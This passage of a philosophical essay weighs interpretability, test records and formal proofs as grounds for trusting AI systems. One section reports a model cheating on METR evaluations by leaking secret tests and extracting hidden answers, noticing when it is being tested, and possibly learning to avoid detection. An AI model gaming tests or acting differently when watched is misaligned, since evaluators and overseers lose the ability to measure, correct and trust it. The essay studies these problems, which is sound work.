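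This protects computational reliabilism from an embarrassing result but also brings it closer to the inspection view. To judge whether a system's concepts fit established science, someone needs to know what the system measures and why that should bear on the answer. London's example of aspirin would have done poorly on that test for most of the drug's history. Durán allows for such cases by accepting that a system that only finds patterns in data can produce justified results if the relevant experts later confirm them, for instance in clinical trials.

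A critic could also have rejected the face classifier just by looking at how it was tested. Durán himself doubts that it would stay as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. And since the labels record who was convicted or wanted, the network could at best have learned to recognise those people, which is different from recognising people who have committed crimes.

### Getting the benefits of interpretability in other ways

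The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, which they can often get without it. Buijsman, a critic of this position, sets out Krishnan's argument in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). People want justification for believing an output, and Krishnan, like Durán, replies that a sufficiently reliable process provides it. They also want protection against discrimination, and she replies that auditors can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers can reduce it without anyone having to understand the model.

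The rule list for re-arrest supports her point about discrimination. Its four lines don't mention race, so someone had to count its errors in each group to find its racial disparities. But these counts depend on the records being right. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model can match the arrest records perfectly and still be unfair. An average over thousands of other people also does little to help a defendant contest his own score.

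Shen (2022) goes further in *Trust in AI*, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will and see what it does is both necessary and sufficient. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device. And a patient could follow every multiplication in the heart-risk equation and still not know whether its estimates are right.

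Like Jacovi and Miller, Shen treats trust as a matter of whether a model will keep to a contract. He defines trustworthiness as a probability,

$$P(\text{the model fulfils the contract} \mid B)$$

where $B$ is all the evidence about how the model behaves. The evidence can include test results, mathematical proofs about the type of model and anything learned by looking inside it. Shen grants that looking inside can be especially useful when data are scarce or when people can't say exactly what they want from the model. That is a substantial concession, since medical datasets are often small and a hospital may not think to specify a requirement until something has gone wrong. Being able to run a model at will is also of limited use to someone who doesn't have the right cases to run it on.

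### How much a clean test record shows

Simple arithmetic gives the most that a clean record can show. Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

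The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher than that, 3,000 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the testers would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

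This is less reassuring for the mole clinic than it sounds. If 5% of moles are malignant, only about 150 of the 3,000 patients have melanoma. A classifier that got all 3,000 right could still miss up to 2% of future melanomas. If 60 of the patients had dark skin, its error rate for such patients could be as high as 5%. And if the 3,000 photographs showed 300 moles from ten angles each, the trials would not be independent, and the record would be much weaker evidence.

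The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Hospitals there could hardly rely on the American record, even though the system wasn't necessarily wrong when it disagreed with local doctors. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another.

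London's reply would be to test the system in each new setting and keep auditing it. This works best when people soon learn whether an output was right. A pathologist can check a diagnosis of a mole within days, but it takes two years to find out whether someone predicted to be arrested again was. Auditing also tends to find problems after they have occurred. Few test designers would have anticipated an error Buijsman mentions, in which Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

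### Rare failures with large costs

If a system makes ten million decisions a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures. That may be acceptable for recommending films, but not for giving radiation. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in ten million, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure, which is rarely practical when each trial involves a patient.

According to Durán, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after its makers failed to test the software well enough to catch critical bugs. The error messages were cryptic, the operators had not learned how to respond to them, and the machine had no separate safety mechanism to stop an overdose when the software failed.

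One reply consistent with the reliability view is to add a separate safeguard. A hospital can install a simple device that blocks any dose above a fixed limit, whatever the software recommends. The hospital can then prevent the worst outcome without understanding the software or showing that it never fails. But this only works when someone can describe a disastrous output in advance. That is easy for a tenfold overdose but not for a wrong diagnosis of "benign", which looks exactly like a correct one.

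Reading the model helps with rare failures only if a person can read all of it, as with the rule list, and nobody can yet do that for a large neural network. For such networks, rare failures are more a reason to be cautious about using them at all than to prefer inspection to testing.

### Doctors who need to combine an output with what they know

Suppose the classifier, which saw only a photograph, labels a mole benign, and the patient mentions that it has been growing. Suppose 5% of moles are malignant, and the classifier is right for 95% of malignant moles and 95% of harmless ones. Before the growth is considered, the chance of melanoma is about 0.3%. If growth makes melanoma ten times as likely (an invented figure), the chance rises to nearly 3%, which may be enough to justify a biopsy.

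In that calculation, the doctor assumes that growth is evidence the classifier hasn't already taken into account. If growing moles also look different, and the network has learned to use the difference, she would be counting the same evidence twice. She can't find out whether this is so from a label and an accuracy figure, whereas a colleague could explain that they had assumed the mole was stable.

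A defender of the reliability view can answer that the clinic should test the combination. Without looking inside the network, it could record what patients report, what the classifier outputs and what the pathologist finds, then work out how often growing moles with a benign label turn out to be melanomas. But by the $3/n$ rule, the clinic would need many cases of each combination, and these soon become scarce. Even an imperfect explanation might help the doctor with much less data. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together.

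Like Hatherley and colleagues, Buijsman objects that an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions, and he cites experiments. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was 86% accurate, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

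These results count against choosing a system by its accuracy alone, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. They also suggest that a better test would measure the decisions people and the system reach together. London's demand for trials that measure how patients fare implies the same test. Buijsman himself doesn't want to ban opaque systems. He would keep them out of roles where people merely check their outputs, and use them in ways that let people explain the final decision without referring to the system.

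Durán and Jongsma agree that a reliable output doesn't settle what to do. If a program correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors will try to keep the baby safe by giving antibiotics at once, and others by waiting for symptoms because of the side effects. So a doctor may be justified in believing the output but not yet in acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that in medicine the line between believing and acting is not always clear. For example, a program that reports a "high" risk has already applied somebody's view of how much risk is too much.

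### Systems that can tell a test from real use

A classifier that examines photographs of moles receives much the same input in testing as it does with real patients. A language model that works on long tasks receives far more information, including instructions, files and error messages, and some of it may reveal that the task is a test. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, a clean record shows only how it behaves in tests, however many it passes.

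Shen stresses that an AI model is a fixed function, which always gives the same output for exactly the same input. But the model can still behave differently during a test, because the signs of a test are part of the input. A machine doesn't need to be intelligent to do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and fully controlled emissions only during the test.

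A test score can also mislead when a system gets it without doing the task. The clearest recent example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June as its new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

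METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended enormously on how METR scored these attempts:

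| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its best competitors.

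To interpret the score, METR needed to know how the model had obtained it. A defender of reliability can fairly say that this is ordinary validation, since testers have always had to check that a test measures what it should. METR also did not have to understand the model's weights to recognise stolen answers. But the testers had to examine what the model did to reach its answer, as well as whether it passed, and this is part of what supporters of the inspection view demand.

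METR also observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", though it didn't publish how often this occurred. The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use, or to monitor real use directly. METR praised OpenAI for monitoring the model's use inside the company, which had revealed several incidents. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust. OpenAI supplied confidential information and had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

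METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. Such models might have improved or might have learned to avoid detection, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two. METR thinks telling them apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers who see a model only before its release do not normally have.

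## The case that a formal proof is enough

A formal proof can cover every case, while a test record is evidence only about cases like those tested. For example, a proof that a program sorts every list correctly covers lists nobody has tried. A proof also avoids the difficulty METR had in scoring GPT-5.6 Sol, because a computer can check it without any information about where it came from.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

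To use a proof assistant, a person or an AI system writes a claim in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact definition, and then supplies a proof. Each step of the proof must apply a permitted rule to axioms or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

Under one such rule, anyone who has proved both "if A, then B" and A can conclude B. To check a use of this rule, the kernel only has to confirm that the A in the first statement matches the second statement exactly. The check is the same whether A is about maps or prime numbers.

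In Lean, this line states and proves a theorem:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The claim comes before the `:=`, and the whole proof is the word `rfl`, which stands for the rule that everything equals itself. Lean builds whole numbers from 0 and an operation $S$ that gives the next number, so 2 is $S(S(0))$. Addition has two rules, $n + 0 = n$ and $n + S(m) = S(n + m)$. With these the kernel can calculate

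$$2+2 = S(2+1) = S(S(2+0)) = S(S(2)) = 4$$

Both sides of the claim are then the same number, and the rule applies. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* gives the same example for Coq, a similar proof assistant. If someone submits "2 + 2 = 5" with the same proof, the calculation gives 4 on one side and 5 on the other, and the kernel rejects it. The result would be the same whether it came from a professor or a program that strings symbols together at random.

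The kernel still has to be right. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has ten rules, three axioms and only a few hundred lines of code. The rest of the software can produce a theorem only by going through the kernel. A bug elsewhere may therefore block a valid proof, but it can't get an invalid one accepted. Users can also run a proof through a second checker that other people wrote.

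On the proof view, this is all anyone needs to accept a theorem. People have to understand the statement and have good reason to rely on the kernel, but they don't have to read the proof or know how anyone found it. The case for relying on the kernel draws on both rival views, inspection and reliability. An expert can read the kernel's few hundred lines of code, and, as Gonthier points out, a checker that runs on many different proofs builds up a record.

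### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody could read long before AI systems wrote any. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found an error that invalidated it. Kempe had used the fact that, after some simplification, every map contains a region with at most five sides. He tried to show that one could always remove part of that region's border, colour the smaller map and then extend the colouring to the original. His argument works for regions with two, three or four sides but fails for regions with five.

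In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the five-sided region with a long list of larger groups of regions. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain a group on the list, and that any such map containing one of these groups could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours. So there is no smallest such map, and therefore no such map at all. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) puts the number of groups at 1,834. Checking them took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

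Appel said that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko accepted the four-colour theorem but sided with the doubters in 1979. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. A traditional proof convinces people, can be formalised, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. No one could go through the proof of the four-colour theorem in a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted the part done by computer because they knew from experience that computers work. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew partly by experiment, and that mathematics could no longer claim a special kind of certainty.

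Secco and Pereira note that he used "survey" in two senses, sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the argument as a whole. A reader can verify each line of a long algebraic proof without seeing why it works, and a mathematician may see why Appel and Haken's list of cases is enough without checking any of them.

Some critics denied that anything had changed. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A mathematician's argument doesn't become a different kind of thing because a student can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that long calculations had always rested partly on experience, whoever did them.

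The philosopher Tyler Burge defended the proof in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. As Duede and Davey explain his view, a mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning may use it without first testing her memory, though evidence that she had misremembered would remove her justification. She infers her next result from the reasoning she remembers, and needs no premise about how well her brain works. Burge argued that Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it went through the cases by a method they understood and could in principle have followed by hand. He did not extend this to a genius whose reasoning nobody else can follow. People can have grounds to believe such a genius, but only from a good record.

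A neural network is in the genius's position. Duede and Davey imagine one that learns from examples which graphs can be coloured with four colours, and that has never made a mistake in tests. If it reported that all 1,834 cases were fine, mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem but not a proof. Suppose instead that an opaque system writes a formal proof too long for anyone to read, and a checker whose workings people understand accepts every step. Duede and Davey argue that people then know the theorem in the same way Appel and Haken did, because their knowledge comes from the checker, not the network.

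Whether this knowledge is independent of experience depends on whether Burge is right about memory, which is still disputed. The question matters less than it seems to for deciding what to accept. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know such theorems partly from experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more confidence than a person's.

A more practical reason to doubt the 1976 proof was that its program might contain a mistake. Running a program again can reveal a hardware fault, but not a programming mistake, which will recur every time. In 2000 Gonthier and his colleagues set out to prove that part of the code in a shorter 1995 version of the proof was correct. They succeeded, but then had to ask whether they had stated the right thing about the code. They decided that the only solution was to formalise the whole theorem, which they finished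 doing in 2005. Some of the proof's 633 groups involve about 20 million cases each. Writing out every case would have been impractical, so they proved once that a checking procedure was correct and then ran it inside Coq.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998, with large computer calculations. The journal's referees worked on the proof for three years. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) reports that they came to believe it but could not check it thoroughly. The full proof did not appear until 2006, and the referees still had not certified all of it.

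Hales had meanwhile started formalising the proof, a project that eventually had 22 authors. A computer can check the main argument in about five hours, but the hardest supporting calculation takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. Along the way, Hales and his colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors and repaired a more serious one in the most technical part of the original proof. They formalised a reorganised proof, so they don't claim to have shown that the original was sound.

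What a person has to read is much shorter than the proof. The formal statement is that for every arrangement of balls of radius 1 there is a number $c$ such that, for every $r \geq 1$, the number of centres $N(r)$ within distance $r$ of a fixed point satisfies

$$N(r) \leq \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

This inequality expresses Kepler's claim. Each ball has volume $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi$ and the large sphere has volume $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3$, so the balls fill roughly $N(r)/r^3$ of the sphere. Dividing the inequality by $r^3$ gives an upper limit of $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$ on that fraction. The second term allows for balls near the edge and approaches zero as the sphere grows, which leaves $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.74. A mathematics student can check this argument in a few minutes, and the kernel checks the proof of the inequality.

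### Whether a proof needs readers

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) published the classic case against this position, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, in the same year as Tymoczko's paper. They argued that people come to believe theorems through a social process rather than through chains of formal logic. A mathematician explains a new proof to a colleague, writes it up if the colleague is interested, and sends it to referees. If it survives, others restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in further work, and mistakes tend to come out along the way. In one of their examples, American and Japanese mathematicians announced proofs of contradictory results, exchanged them, and could find no mistake in each other's work. Opinion shifted only when a third group obtained the American result.

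De Millo and his co-authors attacked formal proofs that programs work correctly. They thought such proofs would never go through this process because they are long and dull, and nobody would read one to a friend. People would have to believe them blindly or not at all. They also doubted that anyone could produce one for a large program, and predicted that a computer would never print "VERIFIED" for a real system.

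That prediction has failed. By 2009, Asperti and colleagues could cite formal proofs of correctness for compilers and for parts of modern operating systems. The idea that nobody would take part was also wrong. The Kepler project drew on a shared library of formal results that many people had built and others can reuse.

The claim that an unread proof can't justify belief is harder to settle. In a 1979 reply, W. D. Maurer compared proof checkers to compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Programmers rely on those instructions without reading them. This comparison supports the view that a formal proof is enough, at least for ruling out mistakes in the steps. So does the Kepler project, which found errors that years of expert reading had missed. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied at the time. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he complained that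 the paper they were both answering had set a sensible approach to engineering against only the most naive supporters of verification.

But besides looking for mistakes, readers learn why a theorem is true and what else the idea might prove, and they can't learn either from a kernel's approval. De Millo and colleagues quote the mathematician Yuri Manin as saying that a good proof "makes us wiser". Formal proofs can sometimes do that too. Gonthier found that his group came to what seemed to be a new way of defining which maps can lie flat because they had to spell out every step. But they gained that insight by writing the proof themselves, and a machine could have produced a proof without anyone gaining it.

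Their other objection is that no proof can show that a formal specification captures what the people who ordered the program meant. Those people describe what they want in ordinary language, and someone has to translate it. Maurer accepted this and said that verification has a formal part, showing that the program meets the specification, and an informal part, judging whether the specification is right. Neither part is useful without the other. The same problem arises when an AI system translates a mathematical claim into formal language. For Kepler's conjecture, the informal part amounts to checking one inequality. For the French railway payroll, which De Millo and his colleagues said had more than 3,000 pay rates, it would have been a major project.

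### Decisions with no specification

For most decisions about people, nobody can write the specification. A proof that the skin classifier is correct would need a formal definition of melanoma in terms of the pixels of a photograph. If dermatologists had one, they could program it directly instead of training a network. In hiring, employers don't agree on what makes one candidate better than another.

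People can still prove narrower claims about such systems. An engineer could prove that a hiring program gives the same score to two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But the program could disadvantage women by marking down career breaks, which more women than men take. An engineer could also prove that radiation software never sets a dose above a fixed limit, but the proof would assume that the machine delivers the dose the software sets.

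*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. It argues that society already holds critical infrastructure to strict standards, and that AI systems at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to show that any system above some level of risk or capability meets those standards. The guarantee would have three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification.

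The proof would then be only as good as its model of the world. Critics such as Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that nobody can model complicated physical systems like the human body accurately enough to prove much about what an AI system will do to them. Supporters can answer that a rough but cautious model may be enough for a narrow job, such as keeping a power grid within safe limits. Either way, people would have to check the model against observations, so the guarantee would still depend on testing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme to pursue this approach in 2024, but no developer appears to have published such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI model.

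### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

Even for questions with an exact specification, a system that never makes a mistake has to leave some of them open. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, adapt well-known results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to show this. They consider an AI system that may either answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties:

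- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trust it if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if, for every question to which a person has a provably correct answer, it has at least some chance of answering correctly.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three.

Suppose the system, $A$, takes a program as input and determines whether the program always stops or can run forever. For simplicity, suppose also that $A$ always finishes and always gives the same output for the same input. Now consider this program, $G$:

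```
run A on G
if A outputs "always stops": loop forever
otherwise: stop
```

If $A$ outputs "always stops", then $G$ loops forever and $A$ is wrong. If $A$ outputs "can run forever", then $G$ stops and $A$ is wrong. If $A$ is accurate, it must therefore abstain, in which case $G$ stops. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is accurate can thus conclude that $G$ always stops, which is the answer $A$ cannot give.

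In this simple case a person doesn't need to trust $A$, because she can run $G$ and watch it stop. The full proof uses a program that nobody can confirm always stops by running it, because it has infinitely many possible inputs. Each input is another program $P$ and a record $T$ of $A$ examining $P$. If $T$ is a genuine record in which $A$ concludes that $P$ always stops, the new program runs $P$ on the pair $(P, T)$ and returns a different result from $P$'s. Otherwise it stops at once. If $A$ is accurate, every program it has approved always stops, so the new program always stops too. But if $A$ ever approved the new program, one could give it its own code and the record of that approval, and its output would have to differ from itself. So $A$ can never approve it, even if $A$ works partly at random.

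The problem remains even if the system's stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that for any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but on which the system has to abstain.

The definitions are much stricter than the ordinary meanings of the words. One wrong answer in a billion would make a system inaccurate, and one question it can't answer would mean it lacks human-level reasoning, even if it had solved every famous open problem in mathematics. Trust here is only an assumption, and people don't need a good reason to make it. If they are wrong about $A$, their proof has a false premise and its conclusion may be false too.

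The comparison also favours people less than it seems to. The person can answer because she assumes that $A$ is accurate. A second AI system could make the same assumption and answer too, though it would have its own version of $G$. People face similar questions about themselves. If someone has to answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?", either answer will be wrong, although a bystander may be able to predict her answer. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

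On the proof view, the result limits how much a checker can settle, but it doesn't cast doubt on the proofs the checker accepts. A proof assistant with a sound kernel is accurate in the paper's sense, and its users trust it. It is accurate because it accepts only what has been proved, so there will always be true statements it cannot verify.

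## The argument that human minds are opaque too

Nobody can formally prove that a defendant should get bail or that a mole is malignant, so someone has to use judgment. A doctor can give reasons for her diagnosis, but she can't observe the process in her brain that produced it, and her account of that process may be wrong. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to reject a machine for being opaque.

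Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, gave the best-known version of this double-standard argument. In outline:

1. People often cannot report the real causes of their decisions.
2. Others accept the simplified reasons they give, even when a lot is at stake.
3. An AI system can come with simplified reasons that are at least as accurate.
4. So it is a mistake to demand more transparency from machines than from people.

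Zerilli and colleagues think transparency is desirable, but they argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard, perhaps because the critics overestimate how transparent people are. According to Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Zerilli later proposed testing machine explanations by whether they help people predict a system's outputs at least as well as human explanations help them predict human decisions.

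### The evidence that people misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which something influenced people without their knowing it. In one of their own, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested that position might have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

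In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at most 26% of these switches. The rest of the time they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

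Both experiments are good evidence that people can give sincere, fluent reasons that have nothing to do with what caused their choice. It is less clear how often this happens in professional decisions. The stockings were identical, so any explanation that cited their quality had to be wrong, whereas a dermatologist who compares an irregular mole with a smooth one can cite real differences. Peters also notices a gap in the double-standard argument. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that human decisions are not more transparent than those of algorithms because people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives. But people who are frequently mistaken may still explain many of their decisions correctly.

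Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by comparing many people's choices, which didn't require any of those people to have insight into their own minds. An auditor might look for bias in an opaque classifier in much the same way.

### Maclure's reply from public reason

Jocelyn Maclure calls this the argument from the limitations of the human mind, and in 2021 he argued that it doesn't remove the need to justify AI decisions. He relies on John Rawls's idea of public reason. In a liberal democracy, people with different religions and values live under the same institutions, so anyone who exercises power over them should be able to justify it with reasons they could all accept, which requires more than telling someone that a program gave them a low score.

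Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Maclure's position before arguing against it. Maclure thinks that comparing one brain with one neural network leaves out most of what makes human decisions legitimate, and he calls this an atomistic bias. A judge may not know why she distrusts a witness, but she has to hear both sides and give reasons for her ruling. The losing side can appeal, and other judges examine those reasons, though her prejudices may survive all this. Government agencies and hospitals have their own review procedures. People therefore don't have to rely on a judge's insight into her own mind, and Maclure sees no equivalent protection for the decisions of an opaque AI system. Engineers can't translate a piece of its code into a justification in ordinary language.

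From this he derives a legal duty. An organisation that automates decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should have to show that it can explain and justify those decisions. A bank, for example, would need to be able to tell a rejected applicant why she didn't get the loan, and "our model is 95% accurate" would not be enough.

The duty falls on the organisation, so it wouldn't necessarily require an interpretable model. Maclure thinks social and institutional solutions are often more trustworthy than technical ones, and he suggests it may be enough for a person to confirm a medical AI system's decision. That seems insufficient if the doctor sees only the word "malignant". She can either form her own opinion, in which case the patient gets her reasons and not the system's, or approve a verdict she can't justify.

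### Da Silva's case for testing and review

Da Silva accepts that institutions matter and argues that this supports the case for trusting opaque AI. If institutions can make up for the limits of a doctor's self-knowledge, they can also make up for the opacity of her software.

Da Silva describes the steps a medical tool may go through in countries such as Britain and Canada. Ethics boards approve the trials, and regulators review whether the tool is safe and effective. Public health systems weigh its quality and cost before paying for it. Doctors who use it must follow professional guidelines, and courts can hold them liable for negligence. Each step produces public reasons for or against using the tool, and none requires anyone to know how it works inside. Patients already accept lithium on this basis. He admits that critics often find the evidence regulators require too weak, but he thinks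 the solution is to require better evidence for all medical products.

Da Silva imagines a tool that has performed well on varied groups of patients and on new data, and whose recommendations lead to better long-term health than the average doctor's. A post-hoc explanation then gives a bizarre account of which inputs mattered. Da Silva would investigate but keep the tool in use. His case differs from that of the pneumonia model, whose strange rule about asthma was a warning that doctors needed to heed. Researchers had checked that model only against what happened to patients under existing care. The imaginary tool has passed a harder test, because people have followed its advice and done better.

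His argument is most convincing for diagnosis, where the patient and the hospital both want the correct answer. It is weaker when an institution has to decide who gets something scarce. Da Silva says that opaque AI can meet a widely used standard for rationing health care, which requires public decisions, relevant reasons and a chance to appeal. However, to appeal, a patient needs to know why she is 57th in the queue. Learning that the ranking software passed its trials gives her a reason to accept that the hospital uses it, but she still doesn't know why it ranked her there. Da Silva claims only that lower-risk tools, at least, can do without explanations, so Maclure's duty could still apply in cases like hers.

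### How giving a reason affects later decisions

Peters thinks the double-standard argument overlooks what people do after they give a reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent. Knowing this, she has a motive to pay attention to experience from then on. Even if her explanation was false when she gave it, it may become true of her later decisions.

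Peters finds some support for this in later experiments on choice blindness. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally preferred. In another experiment, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many didn't notice and defended the opposite of their original view. The shift in their attitudes remained a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

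A typical post-hoc explanation of a classifier can't have this effect, because the program that produces it has no influence on the classifier. Suppose the explanation attributes a defendant's risk score to his age, when the model used his ethnicity. The model will keep using ethnicity unless a programmer notices and corrects it. Peters adds that developers have little reason to connect the two programs. If they forced a complex model to follow a simple explanation, they would probably lose the accuracy that made the model worth using.

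This difference is real, but it helps future applicants more than the one who has already received a false reason. Consistency also doesn't make a reason good. In the experiments, participants became loyal to choices they had never made. Because accusations of inconsistency are rare, Peters infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. But they may be rare because nobody compares a recruiter's hundredth rejection with her first. He acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

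Language models complicate his contrast. The reasons a model writes become part of the text it works from, so they can influence its later answers in the same conversation. But that influence normally ends with the conversation, and the written reasons do not always match what produced the model's answer.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that full transparency may be too much to ask of AI in science, because research done entirely by people always leaves some uncertainty too.

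### Reasons for a stricter standard for machines

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in certain situations, such as when a device malfunctions because of a technical detail. People usually explain each other's behaviour by citing beliefs and aims, and they can describe a machine in the same way. "The car thought the moon was a traffic light" might satisfy a passenger in the Tesla that slowed down on the highway, but an engineer who wants to prevent it from happening again needs to know what in the software caused the mistake. Buijsman similarly argues that explanations help people make the right changes when improving systems over time.

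This argument supports giving engineers and accident investigators access to a system's design, but it doesn't show that every patient needs an account of how the skin classifier works. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, but don't develop, the possible reason that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. A company would wrong a recruiter if it insisted on reading her private diary to find out why she rejected someone. Reading a model's weights invades nobody's privacy in that way, though it may expose a trade secret.

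Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that it therefore deserves the same treatment. In his view, the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are similar from one person to the next, and are fairly safe, while AI systems vary much more and change quickly. An opaque model might discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect than familiar human prejudices. Hill also cites writers who fear that a powerful AI system could follow its instructions in some strange way that destroys humanity, such as turning the universe into paper clips. He says no person would decide to do that, however little people know about their own motives.

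Hill's argument depends only on the claim that people have had a long time to learn how other people go wrong. It doesn't require the stronger claim that human motives are "safe", which is a generous description given how much harm people have done acting on them. Courts know, for example, that witnesses may lie to protect their relatives, but they have had far less time to learn the typical failures of a model released last month.

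Transparency is not the only remedy for this. Hill says the relevant difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed as slowly as people do and that people had observed long enough to predict. So his argument is also a reason to test systems for longer and replace them less often.

### The causes of a decision and the reasons that justify it

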